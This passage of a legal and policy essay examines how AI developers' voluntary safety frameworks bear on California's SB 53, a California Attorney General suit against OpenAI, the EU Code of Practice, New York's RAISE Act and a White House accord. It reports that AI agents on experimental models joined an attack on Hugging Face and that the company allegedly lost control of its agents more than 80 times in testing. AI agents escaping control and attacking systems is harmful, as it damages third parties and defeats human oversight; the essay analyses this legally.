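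The Midas Project would have a harder case today. OpenAI could now argue that the Preparedness Framework is not its statutory framework, and the governance framework specifies no particular safeguards for a high cybersecurity rating. There is no evidence that OpenAI divided its documents because of the complaint, but the division would help it defend against another one.

### The Attorney General's suit

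When California did sue OpenAI, on November 16, 2026, it relied on older laws. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's statutes on unfair competition and public nuisance. The case concerns the July attack on Hugging Face. According to the complaint, hundreds of AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models took part for about two and a half days. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested such models under strict control but "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

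OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). No court has tested the allegations yet. If the state proves them, OpenAI's policies will matter mainly as evidence that it misled people, so whether the company called them voluntary will make little difference.

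SB 53 was of limited use when the attack happened. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state found the attack fell below the threshold for a mandatory incident report. The committee's analysis suggests this was because legislators had narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, and a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. By early December the Attorney General and a state senator were proposing a stronger law, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026).

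### Europe, New York and the White House

Developers may choose whether to sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, but signing is a way to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. The Code is therefore voluntary in a narrower sense than a company policy. OpenAI's governance framework also serves as the public summary of a separate Safety and Security Framework that the company keeps for the Code. Some of OpenAI's European commitments are firmer than its Californian ones. For example, OpenAI says that if it finds it has not followed the Code, it will draft and carry out a plan to correct this, but it makes no equivalent promise about California's SB 53.

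New York's RAISE Act follows the Californian model more closely. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and Illinois laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex could therefore arise in any of the three states if a developer's own wording defines its legal duties.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments. On December 3, Reuters reported that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. That commitment is as definite as Ruth's two warnings, and unlike a handbook, the accord is signed. But the word "voluntary" makes it hard to argue that the companies meant to make a contract the government could enforce. If a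 developer copied the audit commitment into its Californian framework, the Attorney General could enforce it for as long as it stayed there.
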